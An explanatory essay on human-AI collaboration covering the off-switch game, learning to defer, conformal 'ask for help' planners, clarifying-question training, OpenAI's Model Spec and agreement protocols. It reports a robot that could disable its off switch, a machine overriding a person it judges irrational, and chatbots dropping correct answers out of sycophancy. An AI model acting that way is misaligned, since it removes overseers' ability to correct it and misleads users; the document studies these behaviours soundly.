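Their example is a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler couldn't tell a fault from normal driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot creates the most value when its uncertainty about what people want matches the evidence it has. An overconfident robot is hard to correct. Extra uncertainty gives the robot a stronger reason to wait, but a very unsure robot would nearly always ask and get little done. Its usefulness falls more sharply when it has more actions to choose from.

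### The cost of asking

These calculations leave out the time the person spends answering. If that time is worth c points per question, asking in the first example is better only when 14q − 6 − c is greater than 2, so q has to exceed (8 + c)/14. The judge must be right more than about 64% of the time if c is 1, and more than about 79% if c is 3. If c is 6, asking even a perfect judge gains nothing.

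Each question also affects the value of the others. Janeway, the volunteer who gave Fong's robot a very high temperature limit so that it would stop bothering her, could still judge temperature as well as before but had stopped trying. Suppose a person is right 90% of the time when a machine asks her once an hour, and 60% of the time when it asks her every minute. Before subtracting anything for the interruption, each hourly question gains 4.6 points and each of the frequent ones only 0.4. A machine that calculates the value of every question separately, as though earlier questions had no effect on the person, will ask too many. Software agents that request approval for every command have the same problem.

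### Objections to the game

Wängberg and colleagues object to the assumptions behind the formula for Δ because a bell curve is often an unnatural way to describe what a machine knows. In the worked example, the action is worth either +10 or −30, so the formula doesn't apply.

The original model of human error is also optimistic, in that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. At a middling setting of the model (β = 10 in the paper's notation), the person in the worked example would refuse the good action 27% of the time but approve the harmful one, where more is at stake, only 5% of the time. That pattern may hold for someone choosing lunch, but it is less plausible for a doctor facing a rare disease or for anyone supervising trades that take milliseconds, which is one of the cases Wängberg and colleagues mention.

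They also object to the original analysis's method. Game theory assumes rational players, but that analysis includes a player who errs at random. They replace her with a rational player whose goals are random. With some probability she wants what is good for her, and otherwise she wants the exact opposite. With only two options, this is equivalent, because the wrong choice for one goal is the right choice for the opposite goal.

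The payoff is a simpler calculation that works for any set of beliefs. The robot needs five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average benefit if it is, the average harm if it isn't, and the chance that the person judges correctly in each case. Putting in the numbers from the worked example gives 14q − 6 again. (The paper's printed rule for comparing acting with asking drops a term. Read literally, it would mean that the robot never prefers to act unasked.)

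These objections change the numbers more than the conclusion, since in both papers the machine defers when it is unsure and the person is reliable. In the second paper, Wängberg and colleagues treat the game as a possible conflict, which the first paper's friendly setting obscures. Even a machine that is trying to serve the person will not let her decide if it considers her too irrational. She has no say in the machine's estimate of q. If it estimates that she is right 50% of the time when she is really right 90% of the time, it acts without her, loses 4.6 points, and gives her no chance to show that it has misjudged her.

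Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related gap. In their game, the robot can learn what the person wants only from her. A robot with other sources might have a reason to disable the switch, consult those sources, and only then decide whether to go ahead. So although the value of information is a good guide to when a machine should ask, it is a poor basis for deciding whether people keep final authority over the machine.

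### Handing over the right cases

In practice, a machine has to estimate q. One way is to look at how the person has done on similar cases, which is the idea behind learning to defer. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) introduced the term in *Predict Responsibly*.

In an older approach, the machine hands over any case in which its confidence falls below a fixed threshold, regardless of how accurate the person would be on that case. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of reading one X-ray correctly and the doctor has a 60% chance, because the image is poor. On a second X-ray, the model has a 90% chance and the doctor 97%, because she knows the finding from long experience. With a threshold of 80%, the model hands over the first image and keeps the second, for an average accuracy of 75%. If it kept the first and handed over the second, the average would be 83.5%.

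A system that learns to defer aims to hand over a case when the person is more likely than the system to be right, given what the system can see of the case. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) showed how to train a single model to do this by adding "defer" to its list of possible answers. Training raises the model's score for the correct answer on every case, and also raises its score for "defer" on the cases the expert got right. The model then defers when "defer" has the highest score, which happens where the expert is more likely to be right. If asking the expert takes time or money, the designer can require the expert to be better by some margin.

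This improves on the fixed ratings in Fong's robot, but it needs a record of the person's past decisions and the correct answers. The record also goes out of date. A doctor whose past cases were mostly easy will see mostly hard ones once the system starts to filter them, so her past accuracy may not predict how well she does on the new mix.

Broken-leg cases are also difficult. The system can learn that the doctor does better with patients who arrive coughing, if that is true on average, but not that she does better with this patient because she has seen his swollen calf, which is not in its data. Having the system choose who should answer saves her time, but unless the designers arrange for something more, she decides the deferred cases alone, without exchanging reasons with the system.

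### Asking when more than one answer remains

A machine can decide when to ask by using a prediction set, which is a list of answers built to contain the right one at a chosen rate. If the list has only one answer, the machine acts on it, and if it has several, the machine asks the person to choose.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a robot planner built on this rule. In one example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. A language model writes several possible next steps as a multiple-choice question and gives each a probability. The planner drops the unlikely steps and asks for help unless exactly one remains.

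Choosing the threshold is difficult because a language model's probabilities may be badly calibrated. KnowNo sets it from past cases, using a method called conformal prediction. Suppose the designers have 19 earlier tasks with known answers and want the list to contain the right step at least 90% of the time. They sort the probabilities that the model gave to the right step in each task and take the second lowest, say 0.22, as the threshold. On a new task, the planner keeps every step with a probability of at least 0.22. If the model gives 0.48 to the plastic bowl and 0.41 to the metal one, both stay on the list and the robot asks. If the model gives 0.93 to a single step, the robot acts without asking.

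The 90% comes from a counting argument. If the new task is of the same kind as the earlier ones, the probability the model gives to the new task's right step is equally likely to rank anywhere among all 20. The planner leaves out the right step only if that probability is one of the two lowest, which has a 2 in 20 chance. This holds even if the model is poorly calibrated, but a poor model produces longer lists and more questions.

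Ren and colleagues tested the planner in simulation and on real robots, and it reached the chosen success rate with less human help than simpler rules needed. But the guarantee is an average over tasks, so the robot can fail often on one unusual kind of request if it does well on the rest. The guarantee no longer holds if the robot moves to a kitchen unlike the ones in the earlier tasks. It also assumes that the person picks the right step whenever the list includes it. If the robot asked about every task and the person chose wrongly one time in ten, the guaranteed success rate would drop from 90% to about 81%.

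The rule also ignores consequences. Suppose the robot assigns 80% probability to one reading of a request and 20% to another. With a threshold of 0.22, only the first reading stays on the list, so the robot acts without asking. But if success earns 10 points and a mistake loses 30, this case matches the worked example, in which a perfect judge's answer was worth 6 points. The same rule would have the robot ask which of two identical cups the person wanted. Designers can demand a higher success rate for dangerous actions, which lowers the threshold and keeps more readings on the list, but they then have to consider payoffs to decide which actions are dangerous.

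### Whether language models ask

Chatbots often receive ambiguous requests, and studies from 2025 found that they usually guess rather than ask. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues compared how people and language models keep a conversation on track in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025). The models were a third as likely as people to ask for clarification and one sixteenth as likely to follow up with a further request. Early misunderstandings also predicted breakdowns later in the conversation, so skipping a question can do more harm with every turn that builds on the wrong guess.

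Knowing what to ask is a separate skill from solving the problem. In *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) gave models problems that each lacked one necessary fact, and had them choose the question that would supply it. The leading models of the time did well on school mathematics, but picked the right question only 40% to 50% of the time in logic and planning. They often chose the wrong question even for problems they could solve when given the missing fact.

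Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, removed details from descriptions of software faults and let AI agents question a simulated user who knew those details. The agents were poor at telling complete descriptions from incomplete ones, but when they did ask about the incomplete ones, they got useful information and fixed more of the faults.

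These results come from models that people have largely stopped using. OpenAI retired GPT-4o, a common subject of such tests, from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The rates have probably changed since then, but the training method is one likely cause of the guessing, and making a model more capable doesn't automatically fix that.

### Training a model to ask

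Developers commonly train a chatbot by rewarding replies that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. If the rating covers only the next reply, a question looks bad because it contains no answer and helps only a turn or two later, after the rating.

CollabLLM, a training method by Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), rewards a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation. For each candidate reply, a second language model plays the user and the conversation continues for several turns. The method does this several times and scores each resulting conversation on the quality of the finished work and how engaging the exchange was, with a deduction for length. The candidate's reward is the average of these scores. A clarifying question scores well if it tends to lead to a better document or program, and badly if it only prolongs the chat. This reward is close to the value of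 asking in the off-switch game, except that CollabLLM estimates it by simulation and doesn't need anyone to write down the payoffs.

The researchers trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on writing, programming and mathematics. On average, it performed 18.5% better on tasks than the baselines. In a study with 201 people, it raised users' satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. The time reduction matters most for the argument, because it means the questions saved more time than they took.

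The trained model asked for clarification on about half of a separate set of ambiguous questions that it had not seen in training, whereas GPT-4o and the untrained Llama usually did not ask. One weakness of the training is that the simulated user answers every question patiently, so the model may learn to ask more questions than a tired doctor would tolerate. A simulator that sometimes ignored questions or answered carelessly would bring the training closer to the case in which q is below 1.

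### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers also write down when they want a model to ask. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, ranks rules by who can override them. Nobody using the model can override a root-level rule. A user can explicitly override a user-level rule, and hints in the context can be enough to override a guideline, which is a weak default.

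The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the February 2025 version of the Model Spec made it a guideline to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. In September 2025, once its models had begun to act on websites and files as well as chat, OpenAI added two principles for agents. The model should act only within a scope that the user has agreed to, and it should control and communicate side effects. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) instructed the model to work out which actions are "sensitive to assumptions" about what the user wants, and to ask accordingly. This matches the idea of the value of information, by which a question is not worth asking if every plausible reading of the request leads to the same action.

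OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a rough version of the payoffs in its guidance on side effects. The model should avoid irreversible actions, keep its actions in proportion to the goal, reduce bad surprises and prefer steps that can be undone, while balancing all this against finishing the job quickly. Reversibility greatly changes the calculation. If undoing a mistake in the worked example took away 2 points instead of 30, acting at once would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6. A perfect judge's answer would add only 0.4 points, less than most interruptions take away. The model would do better to go ahead and state its assumption, so that the user can correct it afterwards. This doesn't work for deleting a database or sending an email, because by then a correction is too late.

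OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. It tells the model, now called GPT, to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT should try to cover every reading of an ambiguous request if it can, and otherwise seek clarification or offer a safer alternative. It should also check with the user when it expects they might not endorse their request on reflection. A new part on context, described in *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026), explains how GPT should use earlier conversations and stored memories as evidence of what a person wants. Such evidence can spare the user a question, although an old preference may not fit a new task.

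The same revision moved the control of side effects from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly waive it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but also reports an assessment from Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it makes no practical difference given what users could already do. The argument for the change is that needless questions mostly burden the user, who often knows that a folder is disposable. The argument against it is that people may waive the safeguard for the same reason that Janeway raised the temperature limit. Under a related root-level rule, GPT should treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. Without this rule, a model that mistook a live system for an exercise would treat mistakes as harmless and have no reason to ask.

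The Spec relies on examples rather than a number like 0.57, and it would be hard to choose one number that suited both a recipe and a bank transfer. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases. A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec, partly because training lags behind the text and can't cover every situation. Its tests showed broad improvement from older models to newer ones, but they covered the whole Spec, so they don't show how often a model asks when it should.

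In the off-switch game, a robot that is sure of the goal and doubts the person's judgment should go ahead without her. The Spec instead tells GPT to point out what the user may have overlooked, such as that they might regret sending an angry email, and then leave the choice to them. GPT may not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has made. GPT must therefore still ask when its estimate of q is low, but it should explain itself better before the user answers.

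## How an exchange of estimates can improve both sides

Once the model has asked its questions, the doctor and the model each have an estimate of how likely the coughing man is to have a clot. The doctor could average the two numbers or pick one. She and the model could also take turns revising their estimates in light of each other's. Under certain conditions, the estimates move closer together and become more accurate on average, even if neither describes its evidence.

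### Aumann's agreement theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two ideal reasoners who have seen different evidence must still have equal estimates if two conditions hold. They must have started with the same correct probabilities for everything, known as a common prior. Their estimates must also be common knowledge, which means that each knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

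The proof considers all the cases in which it would be common knowledge that the doctor's estimate is p and the model's is q. The doctor's estimate is p in every one of these cases, and an ideal reasoner's estimates are right on average, so a share p of these patients have a clot. By the same reasoning applied to the model, a share q of them have a clot. These are the same patients, so p equals q.

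The economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that if the two state their estimates in turn, they will agree after a finite number of rounds. In 2005 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that the number of rounds needed for near-agreement has a limit, which does not grow with the amount or complexity of the evidence.

A real doctor and model don't meet the assumptions. The model learned its probabilities from hospital records and the doctor learned hers from training and practice, so they have no common prior, let alone a correct one. They also couldn't do the reasoning. To work out what the model's estimate of 10% implies, the doctor would have to consider every combination of scan and blood results that could have produced it. After a few rounds, she would have to consider every combination that could have produced the whole conversation.

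### The protocol, round by round

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replaced ideal reasoning with a weaker requirement that can be checked against past cases. Their protocol needs a tolerance ε, the gap at which two estimates count as agreeing. Let ε be 0.1, or ten percentage points. With the man in the emergency department, the exchange might go like this:

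1. The model, which has the scan and the record, says that the probability of a clot is 10%.
2. The doctor knows about the flight and the swollen calf. She takes the model's 10% into account and says 60%.
3. The model takes her 60% as a sign that she knows something it doesn't, weighs that against the shadow behind the heart, and says 45%.
4. The doctor says 50%. The gap is now five points, so the exchange ends.

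A CT scan then shows whether the man has a clot. Both sides record the outcome before the next patient comes in, without having told each other about the shadow or the calf.

### Conversation calibration

A doctor can be calibrated in the ordinary sense while ignoring the model. Suppose she gives each of 200 patients a 60% chance of having a clot. The model's estimate was 10% for half of them, and 40 of those have a clot. Its estimate was 80% for the other half, and 80 of those have a clot. In total, 120 of the 200 patients have a clot, which matches her 60%. But she should have given the first group a 40% chance and the second group an 80% chance.

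Conversation calibration requires her to be right within each group. In every round, whenever one side replies v to an estimate of v′, the outcome must average v. If p_k is the estimate in round k, and y is 1 for patients with a clot and 0 for the rest, then over all cases that reach round k:

Average of y, given p_k = v and p_(k−1) = v′, equals v

The model has to meet the same condition in its own rounds. Double counting violates it. If the doctor counts the shadow behind the heart twice, and so estimates a 43% chance of a clot for patients of whom 60% have one, the error will be visible in the record.

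Conversation calibration is practical to check because it covers only the latest two estimates. If both sides round to the nearest of ten values, there are 100 pairs to check in each round. An ideal reasoner would have to be right for every possible conversation, and with ten possible values in each of six rounds, there are a million possible conversations. Ideal reasoners automatically satisfy conversation calibration, so Aumann's setting is a special case of this one.

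### Why each disagreement reduces error

Take 100 patients for whom the model said 30% and the doctor replied 60%. If she is conversation-calibrated, 60 of them have a clot. A common measure of accuracy is squared error, the square of the gap between the estimate and the outcome. For these patients it averages 0.33 for the model's 30% and 0.24 for the doctor's 60%. The improvement, 0.09, is the square of the gap between the two estimates. This holds for any pair, as long as the outcome averages v:

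Error of v′ − error of v = (v − v′)²

So if a reply differs from the estimate before it by at least ε, it reduces squared error by at least ε² on average. Now let δ be the share of cases that the designer is willing to leave unresolved. While more than that share are still in disagreement, every round reduces the average error over all cases by at least ε²δ. Squared error starts no higher than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so this can happen at most

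1 / (ε²δ)

times. After that many rounds, the two sides have reached agreement in all but a share δ of cases. On average, their final estimates are more accurate than the first estimate of either, and longer conversations guarantee larger improvements.

The argument requires only that whoever is replying be calibrated. A calibrated model therefore improves on the doctor's last estimate, on average, even if she is badly calibrated. But her next reply can undo the improvement, so the full result requires both of them to be calibrated. That condition is hard to meet because people are typically not good at stating calibrated confidence, as *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) notes.

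### A limit of 1,000 rounds

When ε and δ are both 0.1, the bound is 1 / (0.01 × 0.1), or 1,000 rounds of estimates, far more than a doctor would exchange about one patient.

The bound is a worst case, though, and a loose one for yes-or-no questions. A calibrated reply to such a question has an average squared error of at most 0.25, the error of always saying 50%. After the doctor's first reply, at most 0.25 of error remains and each round removes at least 0.001, so at most 250 rounds can follow. Reaching 250 would require every round to make the smallest possible improvement. An exchange in which the estimates move by 30 points at a time removes the error much faster.

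Doubling the tolerance ε divides the bound by four, while doubling δ only halves it, so designers whose conversations run too long gain more by accepting a wider gap than by giving up on more cases. The bound is the same whether the hospital record contains ten facts or ten million. It does not predict how long a typical exchange will last or whether a tired doctor will still be calibrated in round 12. It also guarantees nothing about a particular patient, for whom the two may well talk each other out of the right answer.

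The number of past cases needed is a more serious obstacle. Collina and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, 1/(ε⁶δ³) cases are enough for their method to become sufficiently calibrated. At the same settings that is a billion cases, or 10,000 years of work for a department with 100,000 patients a year. Fewer may be enough in practice, because the proof allows for outcomes chosen by an adversary, but we can't tell from the theory how many.

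The method can turn any existing model into a conversation-calibrated one. The model first gives its estimate. Its later replies are based on earlier patients for whom the doctor gave a similar estimate at the same point in the conversation, and are set to keep the model's record calibrated for those patients. This is useful if the doctor is overconfident. If only 45% of the patients she put at 60% have had a clot, the model will answer her 60% with about 45%. But these later replies do not use the patient's scan again, so if the doctor is well calibrated, the model will mostly repeat her estimate.

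### Exchanging recommendations

Most people would rather say "let's scan him" than "52%". In a second version of the protocol, each side states only the action it thinks best. They agree when each rates the other's choice at most ε worse than its own, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound on the number of rounds falls to about 1/(εδ), or 100 at the same settings, because every disagreement now improves the expected result by at least ε instead of ε². With five possible actions, each side only has to be right on average for each of the 25 possible pairs of recommendations. However, the model's recommendations have to be based on how much the person values each outcome. If the model is designed to find the likeliest diagnosis while the doctor wants to rule out the deadliest, the result doesn't apply.

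Recommendations also carry less information than estimates, and an exchange of them can get stuck. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical example in which two parties, Alice and Bob, face a yes-or-no question. Alice has two clues and Bob has one. Each clue after the first points to yes or no depending on the clues before it, so Alice cannot use her second clue until she knows Bob's.

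Suppose Alice's first clue raises the probability of "yes" from 50% to 70%. Bob's clue lowers it by 15 points, so he says 55%. Alice can work out his clue from that number, and she now knows that her second clue lowers the probability by another 10 points. She says 45%, which changes the best answer to "no". If they exchange only recommendations, Alice says "yes" and Bob, at 55%, also says "yes". He would have said the same if his clue had raised the probability to 85%, so Alice learns nothing and repeats "yes". With these numbers, exchanging only recommendations leads to the wrong choice a quarter of the time.

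Exchanging probability estimates helps only if the estimates are reliable. Shi and colleagues had pairs of AI agents solve mazes, with each agent seeing a different view of the maze. When language models stated their own probabilities, they often did no better than when they exchanged proposed moves. When the researchers used past outcomes to correct the probabilities before passing them on, results improved for every model they tested.

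The same correction could in principle work for a person who is swayed by the machine. Suppose the model estimates a 40% chance of a clot, and the doctor's own evidence should move her to 80%, but she is reluctant to depart that far from the model and says 60%. If 80% of the patients with that pair of estimates turn out to have a clot, the system can learn to treat her 60% as 80%. This works only if she errs consistently.

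### Agreeing without finding the answer

Two parties can agree, be perfectly calibrated and still miss an answer they could easily have worked out together. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example. Alice and Bob each have a random bit, 0 or 1, and the answer is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Alice can't infer anything about the answer from her bit alone, so she says that the probability of a 1 is 50%, and Bob says the same. Because they agree, the protocol stops at once, although they could have found the answer with certainty by sharing their bits.

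Something similar could happen in a hospital if a surgeon has only the operating plan, which says "left" or "right", and a model has only the scan, which shows the side of the tumor. Suppose plans name the wrong side in 1% of cases, whichever side the plan names and whichever side the tumor is on. The surgeon and the model therefore both put the risk of a wrong-side operation at 1%, and both are calibrated. But they also give 1% for a patient whose plan says "left" and whose tumor is on the right, even though that plan is wrong.

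*Tractable Agreement Protocols* guarantees that the final estimates are better than the first ones, but not that they use everything the parties know between them. *Collaborative Prediction* adds a condition under which they come close to doing so. The condition is that whenever a formula using both sides' evidence would beat a constant guess, at least one side can also beat that guess, perhaps only slightly, with its own evidence. The example of the two bits doesn't meet this condition, because a formula that uses both bits is always right, but neither party alone can be right more than 50% of the time.

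Linear formulas, which add up a weighted score for each piece of evidence, always pass. Suppose a clot score gives points for a long flight, a swollen calf, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen. The doctor has the first two facts and the model has the other two. If they follow the protocol over many cases, their final estimates will be about as accurate as those of the best linear formula that uses all four facts, even though neither side has more than two.

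This takes more than conversation calibration. For every pair of estimates, each side must also do as well as the best formula it could have built from its own evidence. The model therefore has to keep using the scan and can't just repeat the doctor's number. The back-and-forth is also necessary. In one case from the paper, all the relevant formulas are linear, but no way of combining the two first estimates matches what the parties could have achieved with all the evidence.

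The guarantee is only as good as the formula it uses for comparison. In the wrong-side example, the best linear formula gives everybody a 1% estimate, so the surgeon and the model match it without detecting a single error.

*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) shows that agreement can also be a bad reason to stop talking. The paper constructs problems in which the parties agree immediately on a poor action, although a short exchange of the right information would lead to a much better one. Continuing to talk does not necessarily help, because the agreement may break down again, and reaching one that lasts can take more communication than sending all the evidence.

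Their alternative is to plan the messages in advance. An algorithm sorts each party's possible observations into a few groups, chosen for their effect on the decision, and each party reports which group its observation belongs to. If a short, useful exchange exists, the algorithm can find one that works nearly as well, though it may be considerably longer. The algorithm requires the probability of each combination of observations and the value of each action, which a hospital rarely knows in full. Still, the approach suits the wrong-side example, where the useful message is "left" and exchanging probabilities cannot convey it, however many are exchanged.

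### Protecting the person's right answers

All these protocols treat the two sides alike. If the doctor gives up a correct diagnosis but the model's errors fall by more than hers rise, the average improves and the protocol counts as a success. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, object to this equal treatment because people are accountable for the decision and choose whether to consult the machine at all. They set two requirements for the machine and do not require the two sides to agree.

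In each round, the person lists some possible answers, called a prediction set, and can add a message in ordinary language. The machine replies with its own set and message. The person decides when to stop, and later both learn the true answer. Two requirements apply to these sets. One limits counterfactual harm, where the machine drops a right answer that the person already had. The other concerns recovery, or what the paper calls complementarity, where the machine supplies the right answer when the person has missed it.

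The idea comes from an earlier paper, *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), in which Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues considered a single exchange. They proved that the best rule for producing the shortest list that meets both requirements uses two thresholds, one for answers that the person listed and another for the rest. With a single exchange, a designer can set both thresholds from past cases, much as KnowNo does. But people adapt to the model, so their past lists can stop being a guide to their future ones. For example, a doctor who notices that the model never misses pneumonia may stop listing it. In a longer dialogue, the machine's list also affects what she writes next. The 2026 method therefore adjusts the thresholds after every case.

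To see how it works, give each diagnosis a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to it, so that unlikely diagnoses score high. The model keeps a diagnosis that the doctor listed if the score is at most τ. It adds one that she didn't list if the score is at most λ. After each case, τ changes as follows:

New τ = max(0, τ + η(E − α))

E is 1 if the model dropped a right answer that the doctor had listed, and 0 otherwise. α is the harm rate the user will accept, and η is the step size. The threshold λ follows the same rule, with its own limit on missed recoveries.

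Suppose α is 0.05, η is 0.1, τ is 0.85 and λ is 0.60. The doctor lists a clot and heart failure. The model assigns 70% to pneumonia, 10% to a clot and 5% to heart failure. Pneumonia scores 0.30, which is below λ, so the model adds it. The clot scores 0.90 and heart failure 0.95, both above τ, so the model drops them. The CT scan shows a clot. The model has done harm, so E is 1:

New τ = 0.85 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.945

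The model will keep the clot on the list for the next such patient. Each case without harm lowers the threshold τ by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so 19 of them cancel one harmful case. If the model does harm in more than one in 20 cases, τ rises until the model drops fewer of the doctor's answers.

This also explains the guarantee. Once τ reaches 1, the model keeps everything that the doctor lists and can do no harm, so τ can never go above 1 + η. It follows that after T cases, starting with τ at 0, the harm rate is at most

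α + (1 + η) / (ηT)

With the numbers above, the limit is 16% after 100 cases and 6.1% after 1,000. The same kind of limit applies to missed recoveries. Neither limit depends on how the doctor behaves, how well calibrated she is or how good the model is.

The user also decides what counts as harm. In the strictest version, the model must keep the right answer if the doctor has listed it at any point in the conversation. A looser version protects an answer only if she has listed it twice in a row, so the model can drop passing guesses and keep its lists shorter.

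Because the guarantee assumes so little, it leaves a lot out. The rates are shares of all cases, so if the doctor lists the right answer in only half of them, a 5% harm rate means that the model drops one in ten of her right answers. A poor model can also meet both limits by listing nearly everything, which doesn't help a doctor choose a treatment. The guarantee also covers only the machine's list, so the doctor may still reject a right answer that is on it.

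### Fifty people counting shapes

Noorani and colleagues tested whether controlling the machine's lists changes what people do. They recruited 50 people online for 20 trials each. In each trial, a person saw a cluttered picture for one second and gave a range of three whole numbers for how many triangles, squares or stars it contained. A Gemini model looked at a badly degraded copy of the picture and replied with a list of possible counts. The person saw the picture again for half a second, along with the machine's list, and revised the range. After another reply from the machine, the person gave a final range and learned the true count.

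The researchers assigned people at random to one of three settings. The first aimed for a harm rate of 5% and a missed-recovery rate of 50%. In that setting, people whose first range contained the right count dropped that count in 5.1% of trials when the machine's set included it and in 35.3% when it didn't. The second setting allowed a harm rate of 30% and kept the 50% target for missed recoveries. There, people whose first range missed the right count recovered it in 35.8% of trials when the machine's set included it and in 6.4% when it didn't.

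These gaps may overstate the machine's influence. When the machine left out a count that a person had guessed correctly, the picture may have been especially confusing, and the person might have changed their mind anyway. Comparing the settings avoids this problem because people were assigned to them at random. People abandoned right answers more often in the setting that allowed more harm. They also recovered more missed answers in the first setting than in a third one, which kept the harm target at 5% but allowed a missed-recovery rate of 70%. With about 17 people per setting, these results are fairly good evidence for the direction of the effects but weak evidence for their size.

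Even when the machine supplied the missing count, people failed to adopt it nearly two-thirds of the time. The study also didn't compare the pairs with the machine working alone, so it cannot show whether the pairs achieved synergy.

### Choosing between the two designs

The second design is easier to use in the emergency department. Doctors already list possible diagnoses, but few could give calibrated replies to a series of probabilities. The second design's guarantee is much weaker, but it becomes useful after about a thousand cases instead of a billion. The design also suits a setting where the doctor is responsible for the result, because she can keep disagreeing with the model indefinitely without breaking any rule.

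Agreement protocols offer a better final estimate, which the second design does not. A machine that meets both of its limits may still leave the doctor's accuracy unchanged if she ignores its lists. Agreement protocols therefore make more sense where both parties can be trained to reply consistently, such as two AI systems, or a forecaster and a model that work through thousands of similar questions and soon learn the outcomes. However, if the evidence matters mainly in combination, as in the wrong-side example, the parties should exchange facts. Noorani and colleagues allow for this by attaching a message in ordinary language to each list, but their guarantee doesn't depend on what the messages contain.

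A hospital could also combine the designs by having the model give a calibrated probability for each diagnosis and limiting how often it drops a diagnosis that the doctor had right.

Neither design works unless someone finds out the true answer afterwards. A CT scan gives it within hours, but a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Partial follow-up can be worse than none. Suppose the doctor orders a scan only when the final estimate of a clot is above 20%. Clots in the other patients then go unrecorded or are recorded as correct dismissals. In the agreement protocol, low estimates will look better calibrated than they are. In the other design, the system will count some harmful cases as harmless and lower τ when it should raise it. To correct for this, the hospital would have to follow up a random sample of the patients it sent home.

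## How the machine should disagree and take correction

The protocols for exchanging estimates and lists have rules for how each side responds to the other, but ordinary conversation doesn't. If the doctor in the emergency department tells a chatbot "That isn't pneumonia", the chatbot may drop a correct diagnosis out of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user against the evidence. Or it may argue so persuasively for a wrong diagnosis that she gives up a correct one.

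A model advising a doctor has to tell good objections from bad ones. A stubborn model keeps its right answers when the doctor wrongly objects, but it also rejects good corrections. An agreeable model accepts those corrections but never catches the doctor's mistakes.

### What an objection is worth

Even an objection without a reason can be evidence. Suppose the doctor objects to 80% of the model's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. If the model is well calibrated, 90 of every 100 answers it is 90% sure of are right. She objects to 18 of those 90 and to 8 of the 10 wrong ones, so 18 of the 26 answers she objects to, or about 69%, are right. When she objects, the model should therefore keep its answer but lower its confidence to about 69%.

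If the model had been only 60% sure, she would object to 12 of the 60 right answers and 32 of the 40 wrong ones. When she objected, the answer would be right only 27% of the time, so on a yes-or-no question the model should switch, even though the same objection should not change the answer it was surer of.

An objection from someone who questions everything carries no information about the answer, but it can still prompt the model to check its work.

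### Why training on approval produces agreement

The model of people's preferences that developers use to train a chatbot, called a reward model, learns from people's choices between two replies. It gives each reply a score r that predicts those choices, usually with this formula:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose raters can't check a medical claim, and 60% of the time they choose a reply that agrees with them over a correct one that contradicts them. The formula would score the agreeing reply 0.41 higher. A chatbot trained only to maximize the score would agree every time, not 60% of the time. In practice, developers also penalize the chatbot for behaving too differently from how it did before this training, which weakens the effect but doesn't reverse it.

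People do seem to prefer AI systems that agree with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. A single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict. Yet participants rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality and were more willing to use that model again. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier research that traced sycophancy in commercial assistants partly to human judgments that reward agreement.

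### Right answers dropped and wrong answers repaired

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented tests of up to 33 leading models in 13 languages (allAfrica, 2026). The models answered 90% of neutral questions about climate science correctly (Kitson, *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, 2026). When 15 models were challenged repeatedly, their accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points (EconoTimes, *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies*, 2026). *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) notes that most of this drop came at the first objection, and that the report gives no results by model for this test.

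Losses can be much smaller. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of seven models in which users kept repeating a false statement, such as that a square has five sides. The models affirmed the statement in 0.08% to 12.3% of responses, depending on the model.

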